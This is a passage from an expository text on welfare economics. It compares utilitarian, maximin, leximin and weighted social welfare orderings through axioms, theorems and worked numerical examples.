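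Because the ranking can't depend on how much each person gains or loses, it has to give absolute priority to either the worse-off or the better-off person. The other axioms don't favour the worse-off over the better-off. If the better-off person has priority, the result is leximax, which compares the best-off people first, then the second best-off, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers excluded leximax with an extra axiom of minimal equity, which left leximin.

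### Maximin itself

Leximin is not continuous, and maximin violates strong Pareto. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) shows with a short example that no ordering that satisfies Hammond equity can satisfy both continuity and strong Pareto. By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). By Hammond equity and strong Pareto, (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on are all better than (1, 3). These approach (1, 2), so by continuity (1, 2) is at least as good as (1, 3), which contradicts the first step.

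Keeping continuity and requiring only weak Pareto gives maximin. Sakamoto states this for two people, using the version of Hammond equity that makes the change a strict improvement. With three or more people, the strict version is too strong for maximin, which ranks (3, 6, 12) and (3, 7, 11) equally, but the original version is enough. The proof can be illustrated with B, the profile (3, 6, 12). By Hammond equity, (3.01, 3.05, 12) is at least as good as B, and (3.02, 3.05, 3.05) is at least as good as (3.01, 3.05, 12). By weak Pareto, (3.1, 3.1, 3.1) is better than (3.02, 3.05, 3.05), and so better than B. The same argument works for an equal profile at any level above 3, so by continuity (3, 3, 3) is at least as good as B. Conversely, everyone is better off in B than in any equal profile below 3, so by weak Pareto and continuity B is at least as good as (3, 3, 3).

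B is therefore exactly as good as (3, 3, 3), and in general every profile is exactly as good as the one that gives everyone its lowest utility. Weak Pareto ranks these equal profiles, so the ordering is maximin. Anonymity follows from the other axioms, so we don't have to assume it.

| Axiom | Sum | Maximin | Leximin | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
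| Separability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond equity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same ranking after separate changes of zero | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same ranking after any common increasing transformation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four orderings also satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity and full comparability.

### Nothing between the sum and leximin

The 1977 paper left open which orderings besides the sum and leximin satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity when the ranking may use both levels and differences of welfare. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed that, with at least three people, any ordering that satisfies full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability is weakly utilitarian, leximin or leximax, and that adding minimal equity excludes leximax.

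An ordering is weakly utilitarian if it ranks any profile with a higher sum above one with a lower sum. It may break ties between equal sums by another rule, such as leximin. With leximin as the tie-breaker, A = (5, 5, 5) would beat (3, 6, 6), but C would still beat both because its sum is higher. The theorem implies only that an ordering with these properties must belong to one of the three types. A weakly utilitarian ordering need not have these properties, since some tie-breaking rules violate anonymity.

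The original proof is so long that Blackorby and colleagues state the theorem without it, but Sakamoto has found a much shorter one. The main idea concerns the rate at which one person's gains make up for another's losses. Suppose that a gain of one unit for the worse-off of two people makes up for a loss of r units to the better-off one, as long as their order stays the same. Full comparability implies that this rate is the same at every level of utility and for changes of every size. Separability and anonymity imply that it is also the same for any two people, however many others are above, below or between them.

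Now suppose three people are at different levels. A gain of one unit for the worst-off person offsets a loss of r units for the middle person, and a gain of r units for the middle person offsets a loss of r² units for the best-off. The middle person ends up where they started, so one unit for the worst-off person offsets r² units for the best-off. But the rate between these two people must also be r, so r² = r. The only positive solution is r = 1, which gives the sum. If there is no finite positive rate, the ordering gives absolute priority either to the worse-off person (leximin) or to the better-off person (leximax).

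If we also require continuity, leximin and leximax are ruled out and the weakly utilitarian ordering can't break ties between equal sums, so only the utilitarian sum is left, as in Maskin's theorem. The axioms exclude the common view that a worse-off person's gains should count for somewhat more than a better-off person's, but not infinitely more.

### Weaker separability

Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, argues that separability is the axiom to weaken, because it stops the ranking from considering how well off people are relative to others. For example, persons 3 and 4 have the same utilities in (10, 20, 90, 100) as in (8, 30, 90, 100), so separability requires the same verdict if they have 1 and 0 instead. But that change makes persons 1 and 2 the best off instead of the worst off. If a society gives the worst-off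 person's utility a weight of 0.7 and everyone else's a weight of 0.1, the original profiles score 28 and 27.6, so the one in which person 1 has 10 is better. The new profiles score 3.1 and 3.9, so the one in which person 1 has 8 is better. This reversal seems reasonable, since person 1 is no longer the one who most needs help.

Sakamoto replaces separability with rank separability, which applies to positions in the order from worst off to best off instead of particular people. For example, if two profiles have the same utilities at the third and fourth positions from the bottom, changing those utilities in the same way in both profiles must not affect how the profiles are ranked. Changing the utilities of persons 3 and 4 from 90 and 100 to 1 and 0 moves them to different positions, so rank separability doesn't apply to that change.

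An ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, full comparability, the Pigou–Dalton principle and rank separability must belong to a family that Sakamoto calls generalized leximin. It divides the positions into groups, starting from the bottom, and compares two profiles by a weighted sum of the utilities in the lowest group, where a lower position never has a smaller weight than a higher one. If those sums are equal, the ordering may apply a tie-breaker within the group before it moves on to the next. If every position forms its own group, the ordering is leximin. If all positions form one group with equal weights and no tie-breaker, it ranks profiles by total utility.

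The family also contains orderings that separability excludes. One compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, adds up everyone else's utilities. It ranks A first because the minimum utility is 5 in A and 3 in both B and C. It then ranks C above B because the other two people's utilities add up to 23 in C and 18 in B. The order A, C, B differs from both the utilitarian order (C, B, A) and the leximin order (A, B, C).

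Adding continuity leaves only weighted sums with a fixed weight for each position, as the economist Udo Ebert proved in 1988. So the choice between no concern for inequality and absolute priority for the worst-off depends heavily on separability. The weaker axioms don't determine how large the weights should be. Sakamoto describes this as a question of how much inequality a society will tolerate and thinks it needs a political answer, though he adds that political compromises can be unfair to minorities.

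### Expected and worst-case consistency

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos characterize both the sum and the minimum, as rules for choosing one or more options from a menu, without any axiom about scales. Both rules satisfy four conditions:

- Nonemptiness: the rule always chooses something.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which utilities.
- Unanimity: if some options are best for everyone, the rule chooses only from those.
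- Continuity: if the rule chooses an option throughout a sequence of situations, it also chooses it in the situation that they approach.

The two sets of axioms differ only in a condition about uncertainty. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and the rule would choose the same option in both. Expected consistency, which resembles the independence axiom for lotteries, requires the rule to choose that option when we replace each person's utility from each option with its expected value, whatever the probabilities of the two states. Minimum consistency requires the rule to choose it when we instead use the lower of each person's two utilities from each option. Given the four shared conditions, only the sum satisfies expected consistency, and only the minimum satisfies minimum consistency.

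In their example, two colleagues can work in a laboratory or a café, and how much they like each place depends on the weather. Sun and rain are equally likely, and the colleagues' utilities are as follows.

| Situation | Laboratory | Café | Chosen by the sum | Chosen by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Laboratory | Café |
| Rain | (1, 9) | (4, 4) | Laboratory | Café |
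| Expected utilities | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Worst-case utilities | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | Café | Café |

The sum ranks the laboratory above the café in both kinds of weather and for the expected utilities, but ranks the café higher for the worst-case utilities, so it violates minimum consistency. The minimum ranks the café higher in both kinds of weather and for the worst-case utilities, but ranks the laboratory higher for the expected utilities, so it violates expected consistency.

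The table also contains the main step of both proofs. The utilities in the rain are those in the sun with the two people swapped, so by anonymity any rule must choose the same option in both. If the rule satisfies expected consistency, it must also choose that option for the expected utilities. The laboratory has the higher expected utility for both people, so by unanimity the rule chooses it there, and must therefore choose it in the sun as well. If the rule satisfies minimum consistency, the same reasoning with the worst-case utilities shows that it must choose the café in the sun. With more people, the proof moves everyone along by one place at a time until each person has been in every place. Expected consistency then gives everyone the average utility of each option, and minimum consistency gives everyone the lowest.

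If the colleagues know the probabilities, the expected utilities describe what each can expect before the weather is known. The worst-case utilities combine person 1's utility in the rain with person 2's in the sun. They don't describe any possible situation, because in the laboratory one colleague always has 9. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos recommend minimum consistency for people who have no idea of the probabilities and judge each option by the worst that could happen to them. The condition makes sense for such people, but the minimum rule for society then depends on a minimum rule for individuals.

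Expected consistency works only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. If the café's utilities are changed to (1, 9) in the sun and (9, 1) in the rain, anonymity again requires the rule to choose the same in both. Suppose it chooses the laboratory, perhaps along with the café. If person 1 is confident of rain and person 2 of sun, both expect more from the café, so unanimity requires the café alone. But a version of expected consistency that allowed for different beliefs would still require the laboratory. If the rule chooses only the café instead, reversing their beliefs creates the same conflict. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos conclude that no rule satisfies this version together with nonemptiness, anonymity and unanimity.

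### Where the moral disagreement lies

d'Aspremont and Gevers concluded in 1977 that the only source of the discrepancy between the sum and leximin is the information that each one uses. Both satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. If we add separate zeros, we get the sum, and if we add the axiom that permits only comparisons of levels, we get leximin. This could suggest that utilitarians and defenders of leximin really disagree about what we can measure.

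I think this reading is wrong because the disagreement would remain even if we could perfectly measure everyone's level of well-being and the size of every gain and loss. The utilitarian would still ignore who is worse off, and the defender of leximin would still ignore how much the better-off person loses. Since neither could cite a lack of information, both would need moral reasons, which the axioms don't provide.

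The two-person proof for the sum shows where the separate-zeros axiom settles a moral question. The proof compares (m + d, m − d) with (m, m) and then, after a change of zeros, (m, m) with (m − d, m + d). The equal profile is second in the original pair and first in the new one. Someone who cares about equality would prefer (m, m) both times, but separate zeros forbids this. The axiom is hard to resist if we can't compare levels, because then we can't tell which profile is equal. But if we can compare them, the axiom requires us to disregard something egalitarians consider important. d'Aspremont and Gevers remark that the sum's lack of concern for distribution is built into the axiom. The axiom that permits only comparisons of levels instead requires us to disregard the size of gains and losses, so the verdict must be the same whether the better-off person loses a lot or a little.

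A defender of these axioms can rightly reply that a ranking has to work with the information we have, but being unable to observe something doesn't make it morally irrelevant. An egalitarian who can't tell who is worse off could decline to rank some profiles, or rank them tentatively, instead of accepting the sum. The theorems exclude these responses by requiring a complete ranking. It might still be easier to find out who is worse off than to measure gains and losses, which would favour leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers rejected this argument. They thought that once we allow comparisons between people at all, this difference in difficulty is illusory, and full comparability is the only natural axiom.

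Under full comparability and the other shared axioms, continuity selects the utilitarian sum over leximin. Critics of leximin, however, object mainly to the absolute priority it gives the worst-off person. Leximin violates continuity because this priority makes its ranking jump when two people's utilities become exactly equal, but few would reject it for the jump alone.

The disagreement is easiest to see in axioms that directly settle a conflict between two people. Hammond equity does this for leximin. For the sum, Blackorby and colleagues proposed incremental equity, under which moving any amount of utility from one person to another is neither better nor worse, whoever is better off. Together with strong Pareto, it implies the utilitarian ordering, because a series of such moves can turn any profile into the equal profile with the same sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people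 will find incremental equity attractive as a principle of equity, and have similar doubts about Hammond equity. Both axioms are so close to the orderings they support that they will mostly persuade people who already accept those orderings. But we can at least accept or reject them on moral grounds, without first deciding what we can measure. Someone who rejects both, and wants to give the worse-off person's gains more weight, but only finitely more, has to give up separability, full comparability or one of the other axioms in Deschamps and Gevers's theorem.

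## Fixed welfare weights and why they cannot give maximin

Fixed-weight utilitarianism multiplies each person's utility by a welfare weight before adding, so some people's gains can count for more than others'. The weights are the same for every profile. It ranks profiles by π·x = π₁x₁ + ... + πₙxₙ, where the weights π₁, ..., πₙ are non-negative and sum to one. The weight simplex, Δ, is the set of all such lists of weights. For two people it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three people it is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

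With weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the profiles A = (5, 5, 5), B = (3, 6, 12) and C = (3, 3, 20) have weighted sums of 5, 6 and 7.25. One unit for person 1 is worth two units for person 2, whichever of them is better off.

### Why the weights sum to one

With the weights (2, 1, 1) instead, the totals for A, B and C are 20, 24 and 29. Dividing the weights by their sum, 4, divides every total by 4 and gives 5, 6 and 7.25 again. Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two totals is larger, so requiring the weights to sum to one is only a normalisation. A list of all zeros is the only one we can't normalise, and it would violate weak Pareto by ranking all profiles equally.

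Normalised weights give an equal profile such as (5, 5, 5) a value of 5, so the weighted sum of any profile is its representative utility. They are also unique, because different lists of weights give different orderings. Suppose person 1's weight is 0.6 in one list and 0.5 in another. A profile in which person 1 has 1 and everyone else has 0 then has a value of 0.6 under the first list and 0.5 under the second. A profile in which everyone has 0.55 has a value of 0.55 under both, so the first list ranks the unequal profile higher and the second ranks it lower.

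If every weight is 1/n, the weighted sum is the average, which gives the utilitarian ordering. These are the only fixed weights that satisfy anonymity, because a profile in which one person has 1 and the others have 0 has a value equal to that person's weight, and anonymity requires this value to be the same whoever that person is.

At a corner of the simplex, one person has all the weight and is a dictator. The weights (1, 0, 0) give A a value of 5 and B and C a value of 3 each, which matches maximin's ranking only because person 1 is the worst off in both B and C. If persons 1 and 3 trade places in B, the result is (12, 6, 3). These weights rank the new profile above A, but maximin still ranks it below A because its minimum is still 3. Less extreme weights can also happen to match maximin on A, B and C. For example, (0.78, 0.16, 0.06) gives A a value of 5 and B and C 4.02 each, but it gives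 (12, 6, 3) a value of 10.5.

### Weights depend on units

If two people have weights (1/2, 1/2), the profile (3, 6) has a weighted sum of 4.5 and (5, 5) has a weighted sum of 5, so (5, 5) ranks higher. If we multiply person 2's utility numbers by ten, the profiles become (3, 60) and (5, 50). To keep the same ranking of the same lives, we have to divide person 2's weight by ten. This gives weights of (1/2, 1/20), or (10/11, 1/11) after normalisation, and weighted sums of about 8.2 and 9.1. If we left the weights at (1/2, 1/2), the sums would be 31.5 and 27.5, and the ranking would reverse.

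In the same way, we can turn any list of positive weights into equal weights by changing the units. With weights (3/4, 1/4), tripling person 1's utility numbers makes the weights equal. So the claim that person 1 counts three times as much as person 2 has no meaning until we know what one unit of each person's utility stands for. As with the unweighted sum, moving the zero point of a person's utility scale doesn't affect the ranking.

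vNM utilities don't settle the units, since each person's scale has its own. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, discuss what this means for applied economics, where the usual way to judge a policy is by a weighted average of utilities. To study a change in prices, for example, economists often calculate each consumer's compensating variation, the amount of money one could take from that consumer after the change to leave them exactly as well off as before. They then average these amounts. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe this as the default measure in empirical work on industries, trade and health care.

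Suppose a change in prices is worth $300 to a rich person and costs a poor person the equivalent of $200. The average gain is $50. But if a dollar is worth one unit of utility to the rich person and two to the poor person, their utilities change by +300 and −400, so with equal weights the change is a loss. Averaging the dollar amounts is the same as giving the rich person's utility a weight of 2/3 and the poor person's 1/3.

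### No fixed weights represent maximin

The profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all have a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Their weighted sums are π₁, π₂ and 0, which are equal only if both weights are zero. But the weights must sum to one, so no list of weights in Δ can represent the maximin ordering of two-person profiles.

The same proof works for any larger number of people. With n people, there are n profiles in which one person has 1 and everyone else has 0. Each has a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks it equal to the profile of all zeros. Its weighted sum is the weight of the person who has 1, so matching maximin would require every weight to be zero, which is again impossible.

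Dropping the normalisation doesn't help, because weights of zero would tie (1, 1) with (0, 0), and maximin ranks (1, 1) higher. The proof also works without utilities of zero. If nobody falls below 10, we can use (11, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 10) instead. Fixed weights can't give leximin either. Leximin satisfies anonymity, so the weights would have to be equal, but the sum ranks (1, 10) above (2, 3), and leximin ranks (2, 3) higher.

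On a graph for two people, a weighted sum has parallel straight lines in place of maximin's L-shaped curves. We can still write the minimum as a weighted sum if the weights may change with the profile. At (4, 9) all the weight goes to person 1, and at (9, 4) it goes to person 2. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, draw the line between utilitarian and Rawlsian welfare functions here. Utilitarian weights are constant, while under maximin and leximin a person's weight depends on their relative position in the profile. (Worst-case weighting, which takes the lowest of several weighted sums, allows for this.)

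### Weights that support the maximin choice

An ordering has to rank every pair of profiles, but a government only needs to find the best profile it can reach. Fixed weights can sometimes lead it to the same choice as maximin.

Suppose the feasible profiles for two people are those with x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 20 and no negative utilities. They fill a quarter of an ellipse that extends to about 4.5 for person 1 and 2.2 for person 2. Maximin picks (2, 2), because 2² + 4 × 2² = 20 and any profile in which both people have more than 2 exceeds the limit. Equal weights pick (4, 1), where the sum is 5. No feasible profile has a larger sum, because expanding (x₁ − 4)² + 4(x₂ − 1)² ≥ 0 gives 8(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁² + 4x₂² + 20 ≤ 40, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.

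If the weights are instead (1/5, 4/5), the weighted sum is 2 at (2, 2) and 1.6 at (4, 1). Expanding (x₁ − 2)² + 4(x₂ − 2)² ≥ 0 gives 4x₁ + 16x₂ ≤ 40, and dividing by 20 shows that the weighted sum is at most 2. It equals 2 only when both squares are zero, so (2, 2) is the unique best profile under these weights.

Person 2's larger weight reflects what is feasible, not greater need, since both people have a utility of 2. Near (2, 2), person 1 loses about four units for each unit person 2 gains, and the weights make this gain and loss cancel out in the weighted sum.

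Such weights exist whenever the feasible set is convex, meaning that if two profiles are feasible, so is every profile on the straight line between them. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let m be the highest minimum that any feasible profile reaches. No feasible profile gives everyone more than m, so the feasible set doesn't overlap with the set of profiles in which everyone has more than m.
2. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary separates them (a line for two people, a plane for three). In other words, for some weights that are not all zero, no feasible profile has a higher weighted sum than any profile in which everyone has more than m.
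3. None of these weights can be negative. If person 1's were, we could lower the weighted sum without limit by raising person 1's utility, and it would fall below that of a feasible profile. We can therefore normalise the weights.
4. Profiles in which everyone has just over m have weighted sums just over m, so no feasible profile has a weighted sum above m. At the maximin choice everyone has at least m, so its weighted sum is at least m. It must be exactly m, the largest possible.

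The last step also implies that anyone who has more than m at the maximin choice has a weight of zero.

These supporting weights are no substitute for the maximin ordering. They can agree with maximin about the best profile and disagree about the rest. In the ellipse, the weights (1/5, 4/5) rank (0, 2.2) above (1.7, 1.7), although person 1 has nothing in (0, 2.2). They also depend on the feasible set, even when the maximin choice stays the same:

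| Feasible set | Maximin picks | Supporting weights | Equal weights pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 20 | (2, 2) | (1/5, 4/5) | (4, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | Any profile with sum 4 |
| 4x₁² + x₂² ≤ 20 | (2, 2) | (4/5, 1/5) | (1, 4) |

Choosing the right weights requires knowing the feasible set and, in effect, solving the maximin problem first. A government that found the weights (1/5, 4/5) in the first situation and kept them in the third would pick about (0.28, 4.44), which leaves person 1 with almost nothing. In the second situation, the supporting weights rank (2, 2) equally with (4, 0), so they don't single out (2, 2).

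If the feasible set isn't convex, there may be no supporting weights. If the only options are (2, 2), (6, 1) and (1, 6), maximin picks (2, 2), which has a weighted sum of 2 under any weights that sum to 1. But one of the two people must have a weight of at least 1/2, and the option that gives this person 6 has a weighted sum of at least 3.5. Allowing lotteries would make the set convex if we evaluate them by each person's expected utility. A fair coin toss between (6, 1) and (1, 6) would then count as (3.5, 3.5), so maximin would no longer pick (2, 2).

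### Which outcomes weighted sums can reach

The proof above uses only the fact that the maximin choice is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no feasible profile is better for everyone. Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, used this weak notion of efficiency to get an exact match with weighted sums. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, an earlier version of their 2024 paper, that the weakly Pareto optimal profiles in a closed convex set (one that includes its boundary) are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The separation argument shows that every weakly Pareto optimal profile maximises such a sum. The converse holds because a change that benefits everyone raises every such sum.

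In this sense, the maximin choice from a convex set is always a weighted-utilitarian choice. But so are the choices of leximin, leximax and any dictator, because they are all weakly Pareto optimal. Calling Rawls a weighted utilitarian on these grounds therefore means only that he would not pass up a change that is better for everyone.

Full Pareto optimality is stricter because it requires that no feasible profile be better for someone and worse for no one. Under this definition, the match with weighted sums fails in both directions. Che and colleagues illustrate this with an economy that has one unit of each of two goods. Person 1's utility is the amount they get of the first good. Person 2's utility is their amount of the second good plus the square root of their amount of the first.

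If person 1 gets all of the first good and person 2 all of the second, the profile is (1, 1). It is Pareto optimal, and it is also the maximin choice, since person 1 can't have more than 1, but no positive weights select it. Moving 0.0001 of the first good to person 2 lowers person 1's welfare by 0.0001 and raises person 2's by 0.01, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks, so for any positive weight on person 2, a small enough transfer raises the weighted sum. The weights (1, 0) support (1, 1), but they rank it equally with (1, 0.5), in which half of the second good is wasted. So even on a convex set, there may be no fixed weights that make the maximin choice the only maximizer.

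Che and colleagues solve the general problem by maximising weighted sums in several rounds. In this economy, the weights (1, 0) in the first round leave only the profiles in which person 1 has 1. A second round with weights (1/2, 1/2) then picks (1, 1) from these. In general, each round gives positive weight to more people than the one before, until everyone has it. They prove that a profile in a closed convex set is Pareto optimal if and only if some such sequence selects it. In effect, people who first get positive weight in a later round count infinitely less than those who get it earlier.

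The paper also uses a sequence of weights to order all profiles, with later rounds breaking ties from earlier ones. Such an ordering can violate continuity, as leximin does, but it can't be leximin. Leximin is anonymous, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have to tie in every round. The weights would then be equal in every round, and the ordering would rank profiles by their ordinary sum.

In many situations one round is enough. The supplement to Che and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that if the feasible set has only flat sides, like a polygon, then every Pareto optimum maximises a weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. Feasible sets have this shape when there are finitely many outcomes, society may choose any lottery over them, and each person values a lottery at its expected utility. But the weights depend on which Pareto optimum we want, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one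 optimum to another.

### Weights that serve both aims

In 1969, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed choosing an outcome and its weights together. Matveenko explains in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* that Shapley treated weights as exchange rates between people's utilities. "Efficiency" weights make an outcome maximise the weighted sum, and "equity" weights make everyone's weighted utility equal. Shapley required a single list of weights to do both. Yaari later interpreted these two aims as utilitarian and egalitarian.

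In bargaining problems, where utilities measure gains over what people would have without an agreement, only the Nash bargaining solution meets this requirement. It maximises the product of utilities. In the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 20, the product is largest at about (3.16, 1.58). The weights (1/3, 2/3) support this profile and also make the two weighted utilities equal, at about 1.05 each.

This profile lies between the maximin choice (2, 2) and the utilitarian choice (4, 1). *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) shows that this always holds with two people but can fail with three. Suppose three people divide a cake worth 6 to the first, 3 to the second and 1 to the third, and each values a share in proportion to its size. The sum is largest at (6, 0, 0), the minimum at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), and the product at (2, 1, 1/3). The second person does better when the product is maximized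 than when the sum or the minimum is.

Shapley's weights achieve equality only after rescaling. In the original units of the ellipse, person 1 has twice as much as person 2 at the Nash solution, and maximin still ranks (2, 2) higher. If those units measured well-being on a common scale, an egalitarian would have no reason to regard the rescaled outcome as equal.

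## Sets of weights and rank weights, from the sum to the minimum

No fixed list of welfare weights can represent maximin, because the worst-off person isn't always the same one. Worst-case weighting replaces the single list with a set of lists, Π. It calculates a profile's weighted sum under every list in Π and takes the lowest as the profile's value:

W(x) = min {π·x : π is in Π}

Suppose Π contains only (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The weighted sums of B = (3, 6, 12) are 6 and 8.25, so its value is the smaller, 6. If persons 1 and 3 trade places, the profile becomes (12, 6, 3) and the sums become 8.25 and 6. The value is still 6, but it now comes from the second list. The list that determines the value can therefore change with the profile, even though Π is fixed. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised the same formula for choice under uncertainty, with probabilities in place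 of welfare weights.

### The two extreme sets

If Π contains only the list of equal weights, W is the average, which gives the utilitarian ordering. If Π is the whole simplex Δ, W is the minimum, which gives maximin.

To prove the second claim, let m be the lowest utility in x. Everyone has at least m, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so every weighted sum is at least m. The list that puts all the weight on a worst-off person gives exactly m, so the lowest weighted sum is m.

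The profiles that fixed weights could not rank correctly are now ranked correctly. The weights (0, 1) give (1, 0) the value 0, and the weights (1, 0) give (0, 1) the value 0, so both profiles tie with (0, 0).

Requiring the weights in each list to sum to one affects the ranking when there are several lists, though it was only a normalisation for a single list. Suppose Π contains (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that a profile's value is the lower of x₁ and 2x₂. Then (4, 2) has a value of 4 and beats (3, 3), which has a value of 3. If we subtract 3 from every utility, the profiles become (1, −1) and (0, 0), with values of −2 and 0, and the ranking reverses. If Π contained every list of non-negative weights, whatever its total, it would include the list of zeros, and every profile of positive utilities would have a value of 0.

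When the weights in each list sum to one, every list gives an equal profile (c, ..., c) the value c, so the lowest weighted sum is also c. The value of any profile is then its representative utility. Adding a constant to everyone's utility adds the same constant to every weighted sum, and doubling everyone's utility doubles every sum. Worst-case weighting therefore satisfies full comparability. It also satisfies continuity and weak Pareto.

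Adding lists to Π can lower the value of an unequal profile but never changes the value of an equal one. Echenique and colleagues therefore treat the size of the set as the degree of aversion to inequality. A set can also favour particular people. The ordering is anonymous if Π is symmetric, meaning it contains every reordering of each of its lists. The reorderings of any list average to equal weights, so no profile then has a value above its average utility.

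### Mixing the average and the minimum

The simplest rules between the two extremes assign a profile the value (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × minimum, where ρ is a number from 0 to 1. They are examples of worst-case weighting in which Π contains every list that gives each person a weight of (1 − ρ)/n and then divides the remaining ρ in any way. The weighted sum is lowest when all of the remaining ρ goes to the worst-off person. With three people and ρ = 1/2, that person has a weight of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each.

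The value of A is always 5, because its average and minimum are both 5. B has an average of 7 and a minimum of 3, so its value is 7 − 4ρ. C has an average of 26/3 and the same minimum, so its value is 26/3 − 17ρ/3. A ranks above B when ρ exceeds 1/2, and above C when ρ exceeds 11/17, or about 0.65.

| ρ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 8.67 | C, B, A |
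| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5.83 | C, then A and B tied |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 5.27 | C, A, B |
| 11/17 | 5 | 4.41 | 5 | A and C tied, then B |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.13 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | A, then B and C tied |

For almost any ρ, these mixtures give the answer most people would want on both of the reforms used earlier as objections to the minimum and the sum. The first reform lowers the worst-off person's welfare by 0.01 and raises that of a million others by 5 each. The average rises by about 5, so the reform counts as an improvement under the mixture unless ρ is above about 0.998. The second lowers the worst-off person's welfare by 3 and raises that of the others by 0.00001 each. The average rises by only about 0.000007, so the reform counts as a change for the worse unless ρ is below about 0.000002.

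However, how much priority a given ρ gives the worst-off person depends on the size of the population. At ρ = 1/2, a unit of utility for the worst-off person counts four times as much as a unit for anyone else in a society of three, and about a million times as much in a society of a million. The mixtures also ignore inequality among people above the minimum. B ties with (3, 9, 9), because both have an average of 7 and a minimum of 3.

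Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, derive the family in two steps. The first uses four axioms:

- Continuity.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle.
- The weak Suppes–Sen principle, which combines weak Pareto with anonymity.
- The composite transfer principle, which lets a transfer to a worse-off person make up for another that widens a gap higher up.

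Together, these are equivalent to ranking profiles only by their average and minimum, where raising both is always better. For example, such a ranking may put (3.01, 6, 11.99) above (3, 9, 9), because the first profile has the same average and a higher minimum. By continuity, B is then at least as good as (3, 9, 9), even though the gap between persons 2 and 3 is wider in B. Anyone who cares about that gap should reject the composite transfer principle.

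The second step adds full comparability, which leaves only mixtures of the average and the minimum. If an unequal profile has average μ and minimum m, subtracting m from every utility and dividing by μ − m gives a profile with average 1 and minimum 0. Every unequal profile can be reduced to this case, so its representative utility, which we write as 1 − ρ, determines the whole ranking. Reversing the two changes gives the original profile a value of m + (1 − ρ)(μ − m), which equals (1 − ρ)μ + ρm.

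Full comparability excludes, for example, ranking profiles by average times minimum. B has an average of 7 and a minimum of 3, so this ranking makes it as good as an equal profile at √21, or about 4.58. If we add 10 to every utility, B should be as good as an equal profile at 14.58, but the product puts it at about 14.87. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking, so someone who thinks utility has a real zero could still accept it. Bossert and Kamaga also study the rules allowed when only the unit, or only the zero, is arbitrary.

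Schneider and Kim (2020) give another set of axioms for the mixture in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*. They use the mixture to explain empirical findings that conflict with the standard theory, including a social version of the Allais paradox, in which choices between lotteries violate independence.

### Weights attached to positions

Weighted sums with a fixed weight for each position, as in Ebert's theorem, can take inequality above the minimum into account. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, requires that the weights never rise from the worst-off position to the best-off.

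One such list comes from the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For three people the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and the weighted sum equals the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index. B has an average of 7 and a Gini index of 2/7, so its value is 5. The distribution (3, 9, 9) has the same average and minimum but a value of about 5.67, because the value also depends on the gap between persons 2 and 3.

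These rules are also instances of worst-case weighting. Let Π contain every way of assigning the three weights to the three people. Suppose one assignment gives a smaller weight a to a person with utility s and a larger weight b to a person with a higher utility t. Swapping the two weights lowers the sum by (b − a)(t − s), which is positive. Repeating such swaps puts the largest weight on the lowest utility and the smallest on the highest. This assignment gives the lowest sum, a result known as the rearrangement inequality. The table shows this for A, B and C.

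| Weights for persons 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 5 | 5 | 4.89 |
| 5/9, 1/9, 3/9 | 5 | 6.33 | 8.67 |
| 3/9, 5/9, 1/9 | 5 | 5.67 | 4.89 |
| 3/9, 1/9, 5/9 | 5 | 8.33 | 12.44 |
| 1/9, 5/9, 3/9 | 5 | 7.67 | 8.67 |
| 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 | 5 | 9 | 12.44 |
| Lowest sum | 5 | 5 | 4.89 |

A and B tie, and both rank above C. No mixture of the average and the minimum gives this ranking, since mixtures with ρ below 1 always rank C above B. If the weights rose with position instead, then by the same swapping argument the rule would use the highest sum in each column and so favour the best-off.

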